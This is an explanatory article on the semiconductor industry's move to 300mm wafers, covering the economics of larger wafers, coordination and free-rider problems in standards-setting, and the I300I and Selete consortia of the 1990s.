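# The 300mm wafer transition and how rival firms agree on industry-wide standards

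## Why larger wafers save money and why no company wants to move first

The 300mm wafer transition was the semiconductor industry's change from making chips on silicon discs 200mm across to discs 300mm across. Chipmakers planned it in the mid-1990s and moved volume production to the new size in the early 2000s. Each earlier change of size had followed the lead of a single company. This time, competing firms from the United States, Europe, South Korea, Taiwan and Japan agreed on common requirements for the new equipment before any of them committed to building the factories. They worked through consortia, groups of firms that share the cost of agreed work while still competing elsewhere. Companies that train the most capable AI models now face a similar question about shared tests and safety standards.

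### From silicon disc to chip

To make wafers, a manufacturer slowly pulls a cylinder of single-crystal silicon out of a melt, saws it into thin discs and polishes them. A chip factory, or fab, then builds circuits on each disc in layers. George (2009), in *Understanding the Effects of Larger Wafers on the Global Semiconductor Equipment*, compares the result to a very flat skyscraper with many floors joined by shafts and corridors. For each layer, a machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film. A lithography scanner projects ultraviolet light through a patterned plate onto the film, one small field at a time, and a chemical bath washes part of the film away. The remaining film shields some areas while an etcher cuts into the bare ones or an implanter fires ions into them to change how they conduct. Other machines lay down metal or insulator, grow oxide in a furnace, or grind the surface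 flat. The cycle then repeats, and a wafer goes through hundreds of steps over two to six months before the chipmaker tests the chips, saws them apart and packages the good ones.

The industry calls each of these machines a tool. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) reports that an average fab in 1997 used about 40 types of tool, priced from $100,000 to $7 million each. A new fab cost at least $1 billion. One executive told the researchers that these fabs lasted five years, while a fab of the mid-1980s had cost about $100 million and lasted nearly ten. Tools account for more than 75% of a fab's capital cost, according to an estimate in *Factory Integration* (2001), a chapter of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the industry's joint forecast of its technical needs. The cost of a chip therefore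 depends heavily on how many chips each tool can produce before it is obsolete.

Chipmakers buy nearly all their tools from specialist suppliers, and each side has leverage over the other. A handful of chipmakers place most of the orders, and as George describes the market, competing tools differ so little that buyers can play suppliers off against each other on price. But a chipmaker can't run a production line if even one tool is missing. Its engineers also work out many steps by experiment, without fully understanding why they work, and have trouble repeating them on a different machine. So the two sides develop tools together, sometimes at a loss to both. One American chipmaker told Ham and colleagues that it had paid about 20% of the $15 million cost of a failed project to modify a tool, and supplied nearly 40% of the more than 14,000 engineering hours.

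### What the larger disc saves

Chipmakers make chips cheaper mainly by shrinking the circuits, which they do every two or three years, and by enlarging the wafer, which they have done about once a decade. A larger wafer lowers the cost per chip because most tools process a whole wafer, or a batch of wafers, at once. An etcher takes roughly as long over a large wafer as over a small one, so its output rises with the wafer's area. The step from 200mm to 300mm multiplies that area by (300/200)² = 2.25.

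The number of chips rises by more than that. Chips are rectangular and wafers are round, so the rim of every wafer carries incomplete chips that the chipmaker throws away. A common approximation for the number of whole chips is

N = πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

where d is the diameter of the wafer and S the area of one chip. The first term is the area of the wafer divided by the area of a chip. The second estimates the loss at the rim: it divides the circumference by the diagonal of a square chip. Because area grows with the square of the diameter and circumference only in proportion to it, the rim takes a smaller share of a larger wafer. For a chip of 400 mm², a large one, the formula gives 78.5 − 22.2, or about 56 chips, on a 200mm wafer and 176.7 − 33.3, or about 143, on a 300mm wafer. That is 2.55 times as many. For a chip of 100 mm² the figures are about 270 and 640, a ratio of 2.37, so the makers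 of the biggest chips stand to gain most. The formula leaves out defects, the width of the saw cuts and a band of about 2mm at the edge that tools cannot use.

If a 300mm tool cost 2.25 times as much as a 200mm tool and processed the same number of wafers an hour, larger wafers would save almost nothing on equipment. The chipmakers therefore set a ceiling of 1.3 on the cost ratio between the two tools. The ITRS chapter defines this ratio as the price of the 300mm tool divided by the wafers it processes in an hour, divided by the same figure for the 200mm tool. If a 200mm tool costs $2 million and processes 100 wafers an hour, a 300mm tool that matches its speed could cost up to $2.6 million. If the 300mm tool processes only 60 wafers an hour, it could cost up to $1.56 million.

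That condition is especially hard for lithography scanners to meet. A scanner exposes the wafer field by field, so more than twice the area takes, in principle, about twice the time, and a larger wafer saves little on the scanner unless its maker finds a way to speed it up. Intel presented the limit of 1.3 to suppliers as an average over the whole factory, and also demanded that floor space not grow in relation to output. Writing for the toolmaker Lam Research, Hemker (2001) accepted the average in *Reducing Risk at 300 mm* but objected to a flat multiplier for every tool, since some would carry sensors and automation that others lacked. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Transition to 300-mm wafers* (2019) gives a harsher requirement of equal speed at equal equipment cost.

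Capital is only part of the cost, and blank wafers become much more expensive as they get larger, because large crystals are difficult to make without flaws. George describes a later estimate by ISMI, a manufacturing arm of the American consortium SEMATECH, for the step from 300mm to 450mm, which also increases the area 2.25 times. ISMI assumed that each wafer would hold 2.3 times as many chips, that the blank wafer, 7% of the total cost, would cost 5.5 times as much, and that everything else, from equipment to labour, would cost 1.3 times as much. On those assumptions, a finished wafer costs about 1.6 times as much and each chip roughly 32% less. Forecasts for 300mm were similar. Intel (1999) expected fabrication costs to fall by 30%, and the ITRS target was a reduction of more than 30% per chip.

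These are estimates by the buyers, and they all depend on the figure of 1.3. George thought ISMI's projection somewhat optimistic, and suspected suppliers of inflating their own cost figures to bargain for help. Suppliers had good reason to resist. If a 300mm tool does the work of 2.25 old ones and sells for 1.3 times the price, a chipmaker with unchanged output buys 44% as many tools and spends 58% as much on them. Most of what the chipmaker saves on equipment is revenue that the supplier loses. The large chipmakers answered that cheaper chips would sell in greater numbers and that demand for tools would recover. That may be true, but suppliers would have to bear the cost first and wait for the recovery. In Semiconductor Digest's *The 300-mm transition redefines industry cooperation* (1997), a representative of SEMI, the suppliers' trade association, recalled an executive of one member company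 demanding to know why SEMI was "cramming 300 mm down our throats".

### New tools, and robots to load them

Chipmakers keep most of their equipment when they shrink their circuits. The ITRS targets assume that a fab carries over more than 90% of its tools from one linewidth generation (a step in shrinking circuit features) to the next. The same chapter describes reuse as "extremely limited" for the change from 200mm to 300mm wafers. Chambers, robot arms and the stages that hold the wafer all have to fit its diameter, and a process that was even across 200mm may be uneven across 300mm. Some tools need little more than larger parts, while others need a new design. Wafer makers also need new machinery, because a wider disc sags in the middle and they have to cut it thicker.

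The weight of 300mm wafers also changed how fabs handled them. Wafers travel between tools in a carrier, a box or cassette that usually holds 25. In many older fabs, people moved carriers by hand. A 300mm wafer weighs about 128 grams, compared with 53 for a 200mm wafer, so a full load weighs about 3.2 kilograms without the carrier, and an operator would have to lift such loads on and off tools throughout a shift. George judges that people could no longer handle the carriers safely and efficiently. Bakashi, Youngson and Goodall worked for the international consortium that tested the new tools, and their *300 mm Moves into the Next Century* (1999) calls total automation a prerequisite for 300mm fabs.

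Automation makes small differences between tools expensive. A person can cope with an opening that is a few centimetres higher on one machine than on the next, but a robot that sets carriers down on tools from dozens of suppliers must be adapted to each. The industry had already faced these costs with 200mm wafers, for which Ham and colleagues count ten different carrier systems. Chipmakers had to commission custom mechanical connections or buy only from suppliers whose equipment happened to fit.

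The remedy is a compatibility standard. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) defines such standards as design rules that let products work together, such as the thread size of nuts and bolts. In a fab, the rule might fix the height at which a carrier docks and the shape of the features that hold it, and leave the inside of the tool to the supplier. Most such standards are voluntary, and the body that publishes one cannot make anyone comply. It usually proceeds by consensus, which in practice means the support of a large majority and often a formal reply to objections. Publication signals that many members intend to adopt the rule, which gives other firms a reason to adopt it too. In the chip industry, SEMI runs this process. The pressure to comply comes from customers, who can refuse to buy a tool that does not fit.

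Farrell and Simcoe describe two firms that each want their own design to become the standard. Each firm earns B if they use different designs and a larger amount, C, if they adopt the same one. The firm whose design is adopted earns an additional D. If D is close to zero, the firms can reach agreement in a meeting. As D grows, each firm has more reason to hold out for its own design, even though it would rather adopt the other's than end up incompatible.

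### Two reasons to wait: an illustration

Even with a standard for how the tools fit together, someone still has to develop them. Ham and colleagues reported in 1998 that this would probably cost more than $10 billion for 300mm, compared with roughly $1 billion for 200mm. Bakashi and colleagues recall that early estimates for the whole transition ranged from $15 billion to $50 billion. There are two separate obstacles to spending this much, and people often confuse them. A simple example with invented figures shows the difference.

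Ten chipmakers want the new wafers. A full set of tools costs $10 billion to develop, and each chipmaker that gets the tools gains $1.5 billion before paying any share of that cost. The chipmakers that commit split the cost equally, and for the moment only they can have the tools.

| Firms that commit | Cost to each | Net result for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 billion | −$8.50 billion |
| 6 | $1.67 billion | −$0.17 billion |
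| 7 | $1.43 billion | +$0.07 billion |
| 10 | $1.00 billion | +$0.50 billion |

Sharing the cost of the transition is profitable if at least seven firms take part. A firm that moves alone loses $8.5 billion, so if no firm has moved, none will. Once all ten have committed, a firm that pulls out gives up half a billion dollars, so they all stay in. Both situations are stable because no firm can do better by changing only its own decision, but all ten prefer the second. Economists call this a coordination problem. The firms agree on the goal, but each lacks assurance that enough others will move too.

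The incentives change if outsiders can buy the finished tools at the same price as the firms that paid to develop them. If nine firms are already paying, the tenth makes $1.5 billion by staying out but only $0.5 billion by joining. The ninth and the eighth can reason in the same way. Once only seven are left, another departure would leave the other six with a loss and end the project, so the seven may all stay. But each of them nets $70 million while the three outside make $1.5 billion apiece, so every firm would like to be one of the three. Assurance doesn't solve this free-rider problem, because a firm that feels certain the others will pay has more reason to keep its own money.

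In the 300mm transition, chipmakers had reasons both to wait and to move early. Suppliers recover their development costs by selling tools, so they can hardly turn away a late buyer, who gets a machine that others have already debugged. Ham and colleagues observe that no single firm could capture the full return on the investment. Intel and IBM, which had led the two previous changes in wafer size, told them that going first had cost more than it was worth. But a chipmaker that waits goes without the cheaper chips for a year or more and has less say in the design. Firms can also free ride on standards work, since anyone may use the result. Farrell and Simcoe cite evidence of this among the firms that developed 10BaseT, an early standard for office computer networks. They also note that firms often contribute valuable technology anyway, because a place in the standard is worth more to them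 than what they would save by holding back.

### How an industry stays with the worse choice

*Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) examines whether an industry can get stuck with an old technology that every firm in it would like to leave. In the model, each firm benefits more from a technology the more other firms use it, and a firm that switches cannot switch back. The first result is that the industry does not get trapped if the firms have identical preferences and each knows what the others want.

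The reasoning runs backwards from the last decision. Let the ten chipmakers of the illustration decide in turn, each in view of those before it, with the tools again closed to outsiders. If nine have committed, the tenth gains by joining. The ninth can foresee this, so it joins if eight have, and so on back to the first firm, which can commit safely because it knows that the rest will follow. The bad outcome was stable only as long as the firms chose at the same moment, or in ignorance of one another. (The argument does not dispose of free riding. With tools open to all, the first three firms to decide would decline, and the last seven, each now indispensable, would pay.)

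That reassurance depends on full information, and a chipmaker does not know how much its rivals expect to gain from larger wafers or how full their present fabs are. Suppose the first firm in the illustration thinks that either all the others will follow it or none will. It gains $0.5 billion if they follow and loses $8.5 billion if they don't, so it should move only if it puts the chance of being followed above 94%. At 90% it stays where it is. Every other firm may be making the same calculation, and the industry can then remain on the old wafer even though all ten would have followed a leader. Farrell and Saloner call this excess inertia. It can arise without stupidity or ill will when firms are unsure what the others want and would lose heavily by moving alone.

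Talks can help when all the firms favour the change, even if nothing said is binding. Each firm has an interest in saying truthfully that it favours the change, and hearing the others say the same removes the doubt that held it back. When the firms' interests differ, talks can make things worse. A firm that might have moved first, hoping a hesitant rival would follow, reconsiders once it hears the rival's reluctance, even in cases where its own gain would have exceeded the rival's loss. Interests could well differ over wafers, since a chipmaker with new, half-empty 200mm fabs had much less to gain from a change than one that needed to build new fabs.

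Existing fabs give companies another reason to let others move first. *Installed Base and Compatibility*, a second paper by Farrell and Saloner (1986), examines changes that have to happen gradually because so much old equipment is in use. The early movers bear a disproportionate share of the cost of being incompatible with everyone else. The same model can also produce the opposite error, excess momentum, in which newcomers choose the new technology and strand those who still own the old, a position in which suppliers of 200mm tools might have seen themselves.

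A large enough firm can make the change without anyone's agreement by paying for it alone and leaving the others to follow. Farrell and Simcoe list this among their paths to compatibility, and note that a dominant firm may bear much of the cost because it expects to collect much of the benefit. How large the firm must be depends on how much the change costs. In the illustration, a chipmaker with $1.5 billion to gain could have developed a $1 billion set of 200mm tools alone and come out $500 million ahead, but not if the tools had cost $10 billion.

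## Wafer changes led by a single company, 1970s to early 1990s

### Agreeing on the disc

In the 1950s chipmakers had little use for a wafer standard, because each grew its own silicon, cut its own wafers and built its own processing machines. By the early 1960s, according to *Evolution of Silicon Material Characterization* (Bullis, 1993), independent companies had begun to sell wafers, and they and their customers often got different results when measuring the same property, such as electrical resistivity. Buyers and sellers took the problem to Committee F-1 of the American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM), which publishes test methods for many industries. Over the next decade the committee standardised the basic measurements on silicon. A new method took three to five years on average, because several laboratories tried it and compared their results before ASTM adopted it. Where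 the need was real and well understood, the committee could finish in under two years. Bullis adds that attempts to skip steps frequently caused further delay.

The same committee's effort to set standards for phosphors, the powders that glow in displays, failed. Manufacturers agreed that standards would help them, but they kept their recipes secret, and even naming the properties they wanted in their raw materials might have revealed something about them. As a result, buyers and sellers never had a useful discussion. Bullis thinks they might have made more progress by starting with definitions of common terms and tests of basic properties such as composition.

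A wafer's size reveals relatively little about how a company makes its chips, and differences in size were causing problems by the early 1970s, when demand was growing fast and silicon was scarce. According to SEMI (2018), the industry had more than 2,000 different wafer specifications. Many of these wafers were nearly alike, but a fab set up for one could not use another, so the industry had to hold vast stocks despite the shortage. Wafer suppliers responded by proposing a short list of permitted values for diameter, thickness, variation in thickness and the length of the flat, a straight edge cut into the rim. SEMI made the list a formal specification in 1973, though the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *300mm Standardization Activities* gives the year as 1974. According to SEMI, the first versions covered 2-inch and 3-inch wafers (about 50mm and 76mm). By the mid-1970s, more than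 80% of the wafers that suppliers shipped met the specification.

The specification left out electrical properties. An engineer could tell a wafer's conductivity type and crystal orientation from the arrangement of its flats, but the electrical values depended on each chipmaker's process, and buyer and seller still settled those between themselves. Bullis regards this division as a key element in the success of silicon standards. It also kept the stakes low, and D in Farrell and Simcoe's model was probably close to zero, since no wafer maker stood to earn much if its own thickness became the standard.

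Uniform wafer dimensions also let an engineering company design one wafer handler or one etcher and sell it to any fab. Bullis credits the specification and the spread of a common basic chipmaking process with allowing an independent equipment industry to develop. Ham and colleagues date the first independent toolmakers in the United States to the 1970s, with Europe and Japan following soon after. By the early 1980s a chipmaker that wanted a larger wafer no longer had to build every machine itself, but it did have to persuade other companies to build them.

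### Intel at 150mm and IBM at 200mm

SEMI extended its specification to 100mm, 125mm and 150mm wafers as the industry grew, but suppliers had little reason to develop tools for a size that no fab used, so a company had to place the first orders. Intel did this for the change from 100mm to 150mm, and IBM did it for the change from 150mm to 200mm.

According to Ham and colleagues, the leading company bought or made the test wafers that suppliers needed to try out new tools. It also subsidised the development of the tools and signed contracts guaranteeing to buy them once they were fit for production. The subsidies were the most painful part, because the leader paid them even for tools it never bought.

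In its annual report for 1983, Intel told shareholders that it could not add capacity fast enough to meet demand. Its new plant in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, was due to start production in the first quarter of 1984. It was the company's largest fab and the first in the world to use 150mm wafers. Intel's other plants used 100mm wafers, so the company had skipped the 125mm size and moved to a wafer with 2.25 times the area. The fab reached full volume two years later than Intel had expected, a delay that lasted most of a linewidth generation.

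IBM was making memory chips on 200mm wafers by June 1988, according to a press report that Ham and colleagues cite. The company struggled to make the new tools reliable, and one former IBM engineer described the experience to Ham and colleagues as a "fiasco".

The verdict of Intel and IBM, that going first had cost more than it was worth, dates from interviews in 1997 and 1998, when chipmakers were asking suppliers to pay for 300mm tools and had a motive to stress how much they had spent before. But an outside observer gives a similar account. Pete Singer, editor of the trade magazine Solid State Technology, reports a talk by Dan Hutcheson, president of the market research firm VLSI Research, during the later debate over 450mm wafers. Hutcheson said that the companies that led the change to 150mm "really paid for it" and found it very hard to stay competitive, and that IBM had the same problem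 again at 200mm. (He names IBM as a leader at 150mm too, alongside Intel.)

The accounts differ more on who paid for the 200mm tools. Hutcheson says suppliers largely did. George writes that chipmakers paid most of the cost of every change before 300mm, when toolmakers were still too small to finance such projects. Solid State Technology's *450mm wafers* (2007), an editorial, credits IBM with helping to finance the tools, which is compatible with either view. Perhaps IBM subsidised the machines it needed first, which was expensive enough to hurt it, and suppliers paid for much of the rest, including the versions they developed for other customers.

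### Why the leader could not keep the gain

The larger wafers did save money. Hutcheson says that planners expected each change of size to cut costs by about 30%, and that the industry has historically achieved this. But the leader's rivals got the same reduction without paying for the development.

In the 1950s, a chipmaker that built a better furnace could keep it to itself. But when Intel and IBM led wafer changes, they bought their tools from independent suppliers. The suppliers corrected the tools after breakdowns in the leader's fab, then sold the same corrected models to other chipmakers, so the leader's competitors could free-ride on its work. An engineer told Ham and colleagues that minor changes to tools were some of the most valuable intellectual property in the equipment industry.

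In principle the leader could have paid its suppliers not to sell to anyone else, but it would have had to cover the entire cost of development plus the profit they expected from the rest of the market. George points out that toolmakers need to sell many machines to recover their fixed costs, so exclusive rights would have been expensive. They might not have worked either, since other suppliers were free to develop competing tools. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Transition to 200-mm (8-inch) wafers* lists a 200mm deposition furnace from Kokusai Electric in 1986 and another vertical furnace in 1988. In 1991 Tokyo Electron introduced a machine for coating and developing wafers, and ULVAC introduced an ion implanter.

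George dates the start of 200mm manufacturing to 1993, apparently meaning in the industry at large, which is five years after IBM's first reported production. IBM spent at least part of that lead working with tools that were not yet reliable, so it had the new wafer to itself when making money from it was hardest. Companies that came later could buy more mature tools.

### Ten carriers and no common opening

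The 200mm change also left fabs with equipment that did not fit together. SEMI had issued a specification for the 200mm wafer itself, with a small notch in the rim in place of the flat, but there was no equivalent specification for the tools. By the late 1980s, according to Solid State Technology, suppliers were building 200mm tools that could load wafers automatically from open cassettes, and each supplier decided where the cassette should go. A report by the consultancy Integrated Circuit Engineering, quoted by Ham and colleagues, found no standard interface on 200mm equipment. The load port, the opening where a carrier docks, differed in height, depth and loading direction between manufacturers and between types of tool.

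The ten carrier systems multiplied these differences (the 300mm consortia later accepted two). A supplier that wanted to sell to every fab had to offer a version of its machine for each system. If its customers also wanted, hypothetically, two loading heights and two loading directions, it would have to design and support up to 40 configurations of one machine. For chipmakers, the variety meant custom interfaces and fewer suppliers to choose from. Automation of whole fabs began in the 200mm generation, according to the Japanese museum's account of standardisation, so these mismatches appeared just as they were becoming expensive.

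Although IBM's orders mattered most, it had little reason to prevent this, because it needed tools that fitted its own fab. Persuading every supplier to build the same opening for all customers would have taken time and money, and most of the benefit would have gone to other chipmakers. A single leading company could therefore get the tools built without giving anyone much reason to make them compatible.

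Standardising the equipment afterwards would have been difficult. Bullis warns that a standard can come too early, when nobody yet knows the right values, or too late, when the market already offers too many alternatives. His example of the first error is the measurement of oxygen in silicon. Laboratories measure how much infrared light the wafer absorbs and multiply by a conversion factor to get the oxygen content. ASTM adopted three factors between 1964 and 1980, and a Japanese standards body then chose a fourth. The largest was nearly twice the smallest, so two laboratories could measure the same absorption and report very different amounts of oxygen. Standards bodies from several countries had to run a joint experiment to settle which factor to use.

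The industry made the second error with load ports. By the time it might have agreed on a common opening, fabs were full of machines with different openings, and a new standard would have matched only some of them. A new wafer size offered a fresh start because chipmakers would have to replace nearly all the equipment anyway. Myers (1997), writing as president of SEMI in *The I300I/J300 Joint Guidance Agreement*, said past conversions indicated that early standardisation reduces the number of options suppliers must develop and support.

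### What 300mm was expected to cost

Chipmakers' costs had already jumped in the move from 150mm to 200mm wafers, which required larger equipment. The forecasts for 300mm were much higher, but they measured different things, and comparing the largest 300mm figure with the smallest 200mm one exaggerates the increase.

| Wafer | Source | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200mm | Ham and colleagues | About $1 billion | Development of the tools |
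| 200mm | VLSI Research, in George | $1.3 billion | Research and development for the change |
| 300mm | Ham and colleagues | More than $10 billion | Development of the tools |
| 300mm | SEMI, in Myers | More than $14 billion | Cost to suppliers of equipment and materials |
| 300mm | High estimate in Ham and colleagues | $30 billion | $14 billion for suppliers' development, the rest for chipmakers to put the new systems into use |
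| 300mm | Bakashi and colleagues | $15–50 billion | The whole transition |

The fairest comparison is between the two figures that Ham and colleagues give for developing tools, which imply at least a tenfold increase. American consumer prices rose by only about half between the mid-1980s and 1997, so inflation explains little of it. All the numbers are rough, because many suppliers and chipmakers each paid part of the bill and no one had a full set of accounts. The forecasters also had their own interests. SEMI represented the suppliers, who gained from a high figure when they asked customers for help. Frank Robertson, who ran the chipmakers' international consortium, wanted suppliers to accept common rules, and warned in Solid State Technology's *One book for 300 mm* (1997) that the cost would be "prohibitive" without standardisation.

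Even the lowest of these figures for 300mm was more than a single leading company could afford. Intel was the world's largest chipmaker in 1995, with chip sales of $13.6 billion. The leading American producers spent nearly 12% of their sales on research and development in 1996, according to Ham and colleagues. At that rate, a company of Intel's size would have spent about $1.6 billion a year on all its research and development. Paying $10 billion for 300mm tools would have used up about six years of that budget, compared with less than eight months for a $1 billion set of 200mm tools.

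With no company willing to lead, the industry also lost its usual way of choosing the next wafer size. Intel's orders had established 150mm as the standard, and IBM's had done the same for 200mm. A SEMI representative recalled in Semiconductor Digest that in 1994 the chipmakers planning the next change included advocates for every size from 250mm to 450mm. Suppliers could not have survived the cost of developing tools for all of them.

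## Chipmakers form I300I, J300 and Selete, 1994 to 1998

Chipmakers were discussing half a dozen wafer sizes, and SEMI, whose members supplied them, set out to get them to choose one. George Lee, who later ran SEMI's 300mm programme, recalled in Semiconductor Digest that the effort began in April 1994 at a summit of the world's chip consortia in Geneva. According to Lee, all the chipmakers did there was "agree to agree". After months of further meetings, they settled on 300mm that December. None of them was yet paying suppliers to develop a particular size, so they lost little by giving up the one they preferred.

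The December agreement fixed a diameter, and three new bodies took on the work of specifying the tools and testing whether they worked. The first was J300, a volunteer round table that five Japanese industry organisations set up in 1994, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. It brought together chipmakers, toolmakers and materials companies to settle what Japan wanted from 300mm standards. In November 1995, 13 chipmakers from the United States, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan founded the International 300mm Initiative (I300I) in Austin, Texas, as a subsidiary of SEMATECH. Three months later, ten Japanese chipmakers founded Semiconductor Leading Edge Technologies (Selete), a jointly owned company in Yokohama, to evaluate and improve 300mm tools.

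Ham and colleagues give the founding members of I300I and Selete and their sales of chips in 1995.

| Consortium and region | Founding members | Chip sales in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| I300I, United States | Intel, Texas Instruments, Motorola, IBM, AMD, Lucent | $38.4 billion |
| I300I, Europe | SGS-Thomson (now STMicroelectronics), Philips, Siemens | $8.3 billion |
| I300I, South Korea and Taiwan | Samsung, Hyundai, LG Semicon, TSMC | $17.6 billion |
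| Selete, Japan | NEC, Hitachi, Toshiba, Mitsubishi, Fujitsu, Matsushita, Sanyo, Oki, Sharp, Sony | $47.4 billion |

Going by the same data, I300I's members made about 44% of the world's chip sales and Selete's about 33%. Only two of the 25 largest chipmakers, Micron (ranked 15th) and National Semiconductor (19th), stayed out of both. Micron had been a founding member of SEMATECH but left in 1992. National Semiconductor belonged to SEMATECH but did not join I300I at the start. If tool purchases roughly follow chip sales, a supplier that built a tool neither consortium wanted would have had about a quarter of the market left to sell to.

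### What I300I took from SEMATECH

SEMATECH dates from 1987, when Japanese companies were overtaking American chipmakers. Its members and the US Defense Department each paid about $100 million a year. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore described its early troubles at a workshop whose proceedings the National Research Council published as *Securing the Future* (2003). The original plan was to run two production lines, using memory-chip processes from IBM and AT&T. But some members expected to receive the next generation of technology, while others expected joint research on manufacturing. The consortium spent heavily with few results. It also found that it could not improve manufacturing much without running a factory at full volume.

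Ham and colleagues more bluntly attribute the failure to the members' refusal to share processes that were critical to their success in the market. Phosphor makers had run into the same problem. In its second year, SEMATECH shifted its focus from its members' processes to their suppliers' tools. A more reliable etcher, for example, helps every chipmaker that buys one, and none has to reveal how it uses the machine. Contracts with suppliers rose from about 20% of SEMATECH's budget in 1988 to more than 60% in 1991.

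The suppliers also had secrets, and they worried that rivals would learn them in a shared laboratory. SEMATECH responded by moving most equipment projects to the suppliers' own plants and generally letting suppliers keep the inventions. I300I adopted both practices, along with SEMATECH's system of borrowed staff. Engineers on loan from the members filled about 90% of I300I's technical posts and took what they learned back to their employers. I300I also adopted SEMATECH's method for calculating a tool's cost of ownership, which is its lifetime cost relative to what it produces. Intel estimated that using this method had more than halved the operating costs of one etcher.

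I300I tested the tools that suppliers brought and left the improvements to them, rather than paying suppliers to develop tools as SEMATECH had. SEMATECH had obtained 89 patents between 1989 and 1996, while I300I did not expect to own any intellectual property from its work with suppliers.

No government paid for I300I, but by 1996 the US government had put roughly $850 million into SEMATECH, which supplied I300I's methods, managers and rented clean room. At the workshop where Moore spoke, Clark McFadden, the lawyer who chaired the panel, thought SEMATECH was unlikely to have formed without the government, because most companies felt they had to join once it was involved. I300I is therefore a doubtful example of what rival firms can organise without government help.

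### What antitrust law allowed

Thirteen competitors who meet to decide what they want from their suppliers risk an antitrust suit. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their effects, and a private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case normally collects three times its losses. Congress relaxed both rules for joint research in the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. Under the act, courts must judge a research venture by whether it is reasonable, taking into account its effects on competition. If the venture has notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, a successful plaintiff recovers only its actual losses, with interest and legal costs. A defendant can recover its legal costs if the suit was frivolous.

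To qualify for the limit on damages, the companies must file within 90 days of signing a written agreement and disclose who they are and what they plan to do. The Justice Department then publishes a brief notice in the Federal Register. I300I filed on 15 August 1996, and its *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1996) appeared that September. The notice lists the 13 chipmakers and describes their plans to set common performance targets for equipment, materials, software and facilities, and to demonstrate 300mm tools. If I300I met the filing deadline, its members signed no earlier than mid-May, about six months after the initiative began.

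The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, named in the notice's title, had extended the 1984 law to joint production. That made little difference to I300I, which produced nothing for sale. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) calls the protection a "partial antitrust exemption". A venture that unreasonably harms competition still breaks the law, and the enforcement agencies can still investigate it. The act also does not protect members who divide a market among themselves, restrict what any of them produces outside the venture, or exchange information on prices, sales or costs that the venture does not reasonably require.

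I300I's members could therefore test an etcher together and publish a target for its reliability. The act would not have covered an agreement that none of them would open a 300mm fab before 2000, because such an agreement would have restricted their own production. The act also does not affect liability in other countries, and seven of the 13 members were foreign. In 2004 Congress extended similar protection to organisations that issue voluntary consensus standards, but expressly excluded the companies that help write them.

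Moore thought the freedom to talk was one of SEMATECH's major contributions. Before the law changed, chipmakers feared antitrust suits and discussed their work with one another only at certain conferences. Once they could talk, they found they were all moving in generally the same direction and working on essentially the same problems. This removed some of the doubt that causes excess inertia in Farrell and Saloner's model.

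### Why the Japanese companies stayed apart

SEMATECH invited the Japanese chipmakers to join I300I. The Semiconductor Industry Research Institute Japan (SIRIJ), a think tank that the ten largest of them had founded in 1994, declined on their behalf in a July 1995 letter. Its director cited the distance to Texas, the language barrier and differing manufacturing philosophies. On the last, he wrote that a few leading Japanese companies still believed they needed unique production equipment to set their products apart. That explanation may have been sincere, but it doesn't account for why the same companies then agreed to test equipment with one another.

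Conditions in Japan explain more. Japanese chipmakers were losing memory chip sales to South Korean and Taiwanese companies and had made little headway in microprocessors. Yoichi Unno of SIRIJ told the National Research Council workshop that many of them could not afford to develop 300mm equipment. They first sought government money for a 300mm programme and for five projects on more advanced technology. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry agreed to fund only the advanced projects, through a separate consortium called the Association of Super-Advanced Electronics Technologies (ASET). Ham and colleagues suggest that new trade rules on research subsidies may have been the reason. The companies paid for the 300mm work themselves through Selete.

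In practice the public and private programmes worked closely together. ASET rented clean-room space from Selete, and in 1997 it gave Selete the results of a lithography project to develop further. A consortium in Texas could not have offered the Japanese companies this link to a public programme.

American politics also made it harder for Japanese firms to join I300I. SEMATECH existed to help American companies compete with Japanese ones, and in 1988 it had turned away NEC, which had a plant in the United States. A SEMATECH executive speculated to Ham and colleagues that Congress might have stopped I300I if Japanese firms had joined. It is unclear how much SEMATECH wanted them to accept its invitation.

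### Two ways to spend the members' money

The two consortia had similar aims, but Selete's members paid for much more of the work.

| | I300I | Selete |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $26 million for the first 18 months, then about $24 million a year | About $280 million over five years, or $56 million a year |
| Average cost per member | About $1.8 million a year | $5.6 million a year |
| Staff | About 68 | About 150 |
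| Main place of testing | Suppliers' plants, and a clean room rented from SEMATECH | Its own clean room at a Hitachi laboratory |
| Cost of test wafers | I300I 20%, supplier 80% | Selete 100% |
| Ownership of inventions | Supplier | Selete, in most cases jointly with the supplier |

Early plans for I300I included a budget of up to $100 million a year, but the prospective members chose a smaller, cheaper project. Ham and colleagues connect this choice to the strength of the American industry in 1995, when its chipmakers felt less need for a large joint effort than their Japanese rivals did. Free riding may also have contributed.

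A supplier might pay $800,000 for wafers in a reliability test with I300I and nothing in one with Selete. Such a test could use 1,000 or more wafers at about $1,000 each. Frank Robertson, I300I's general manager, advised suppliers to include the expense in their 1997 budgets. "You don't want a half-million dollar surprise," he told them, according to Semiconductor Digest's *300-mm is hot at Tokyo Semicon* (1997).

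When Selete's engineers suggested an improvement to a tool, Selete expected to share in the resulting patent, and it planned to apply for 10 to 20 patents by the end of its 1998 financial year. It also did most of its testing in one building, which revived the fear of leaks. An executive at a large American supplier told Ham and colleagues that the company had delayed sending Selete its most critical tool until it got better safeguards. Selete's chief operating officer, Hiroyoshi Komiya, said he knew of no supplier reluctant to place tools there. Even so, Selete put up temporary barriers between similar machines and moved some evaluations to suppliers' plants.

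Selete's members seem to have been reasonably satisfied. Unno reported that in 1999 almost 80% of the managers who graded the timing, efficiency and results of the work found them acceptable. He called this "not bad, but maybe an easy path". By the time of the workshop, Selete had an eleventh shareholder, Rohm, and an annual budget of about $100 million, none of it from the government.

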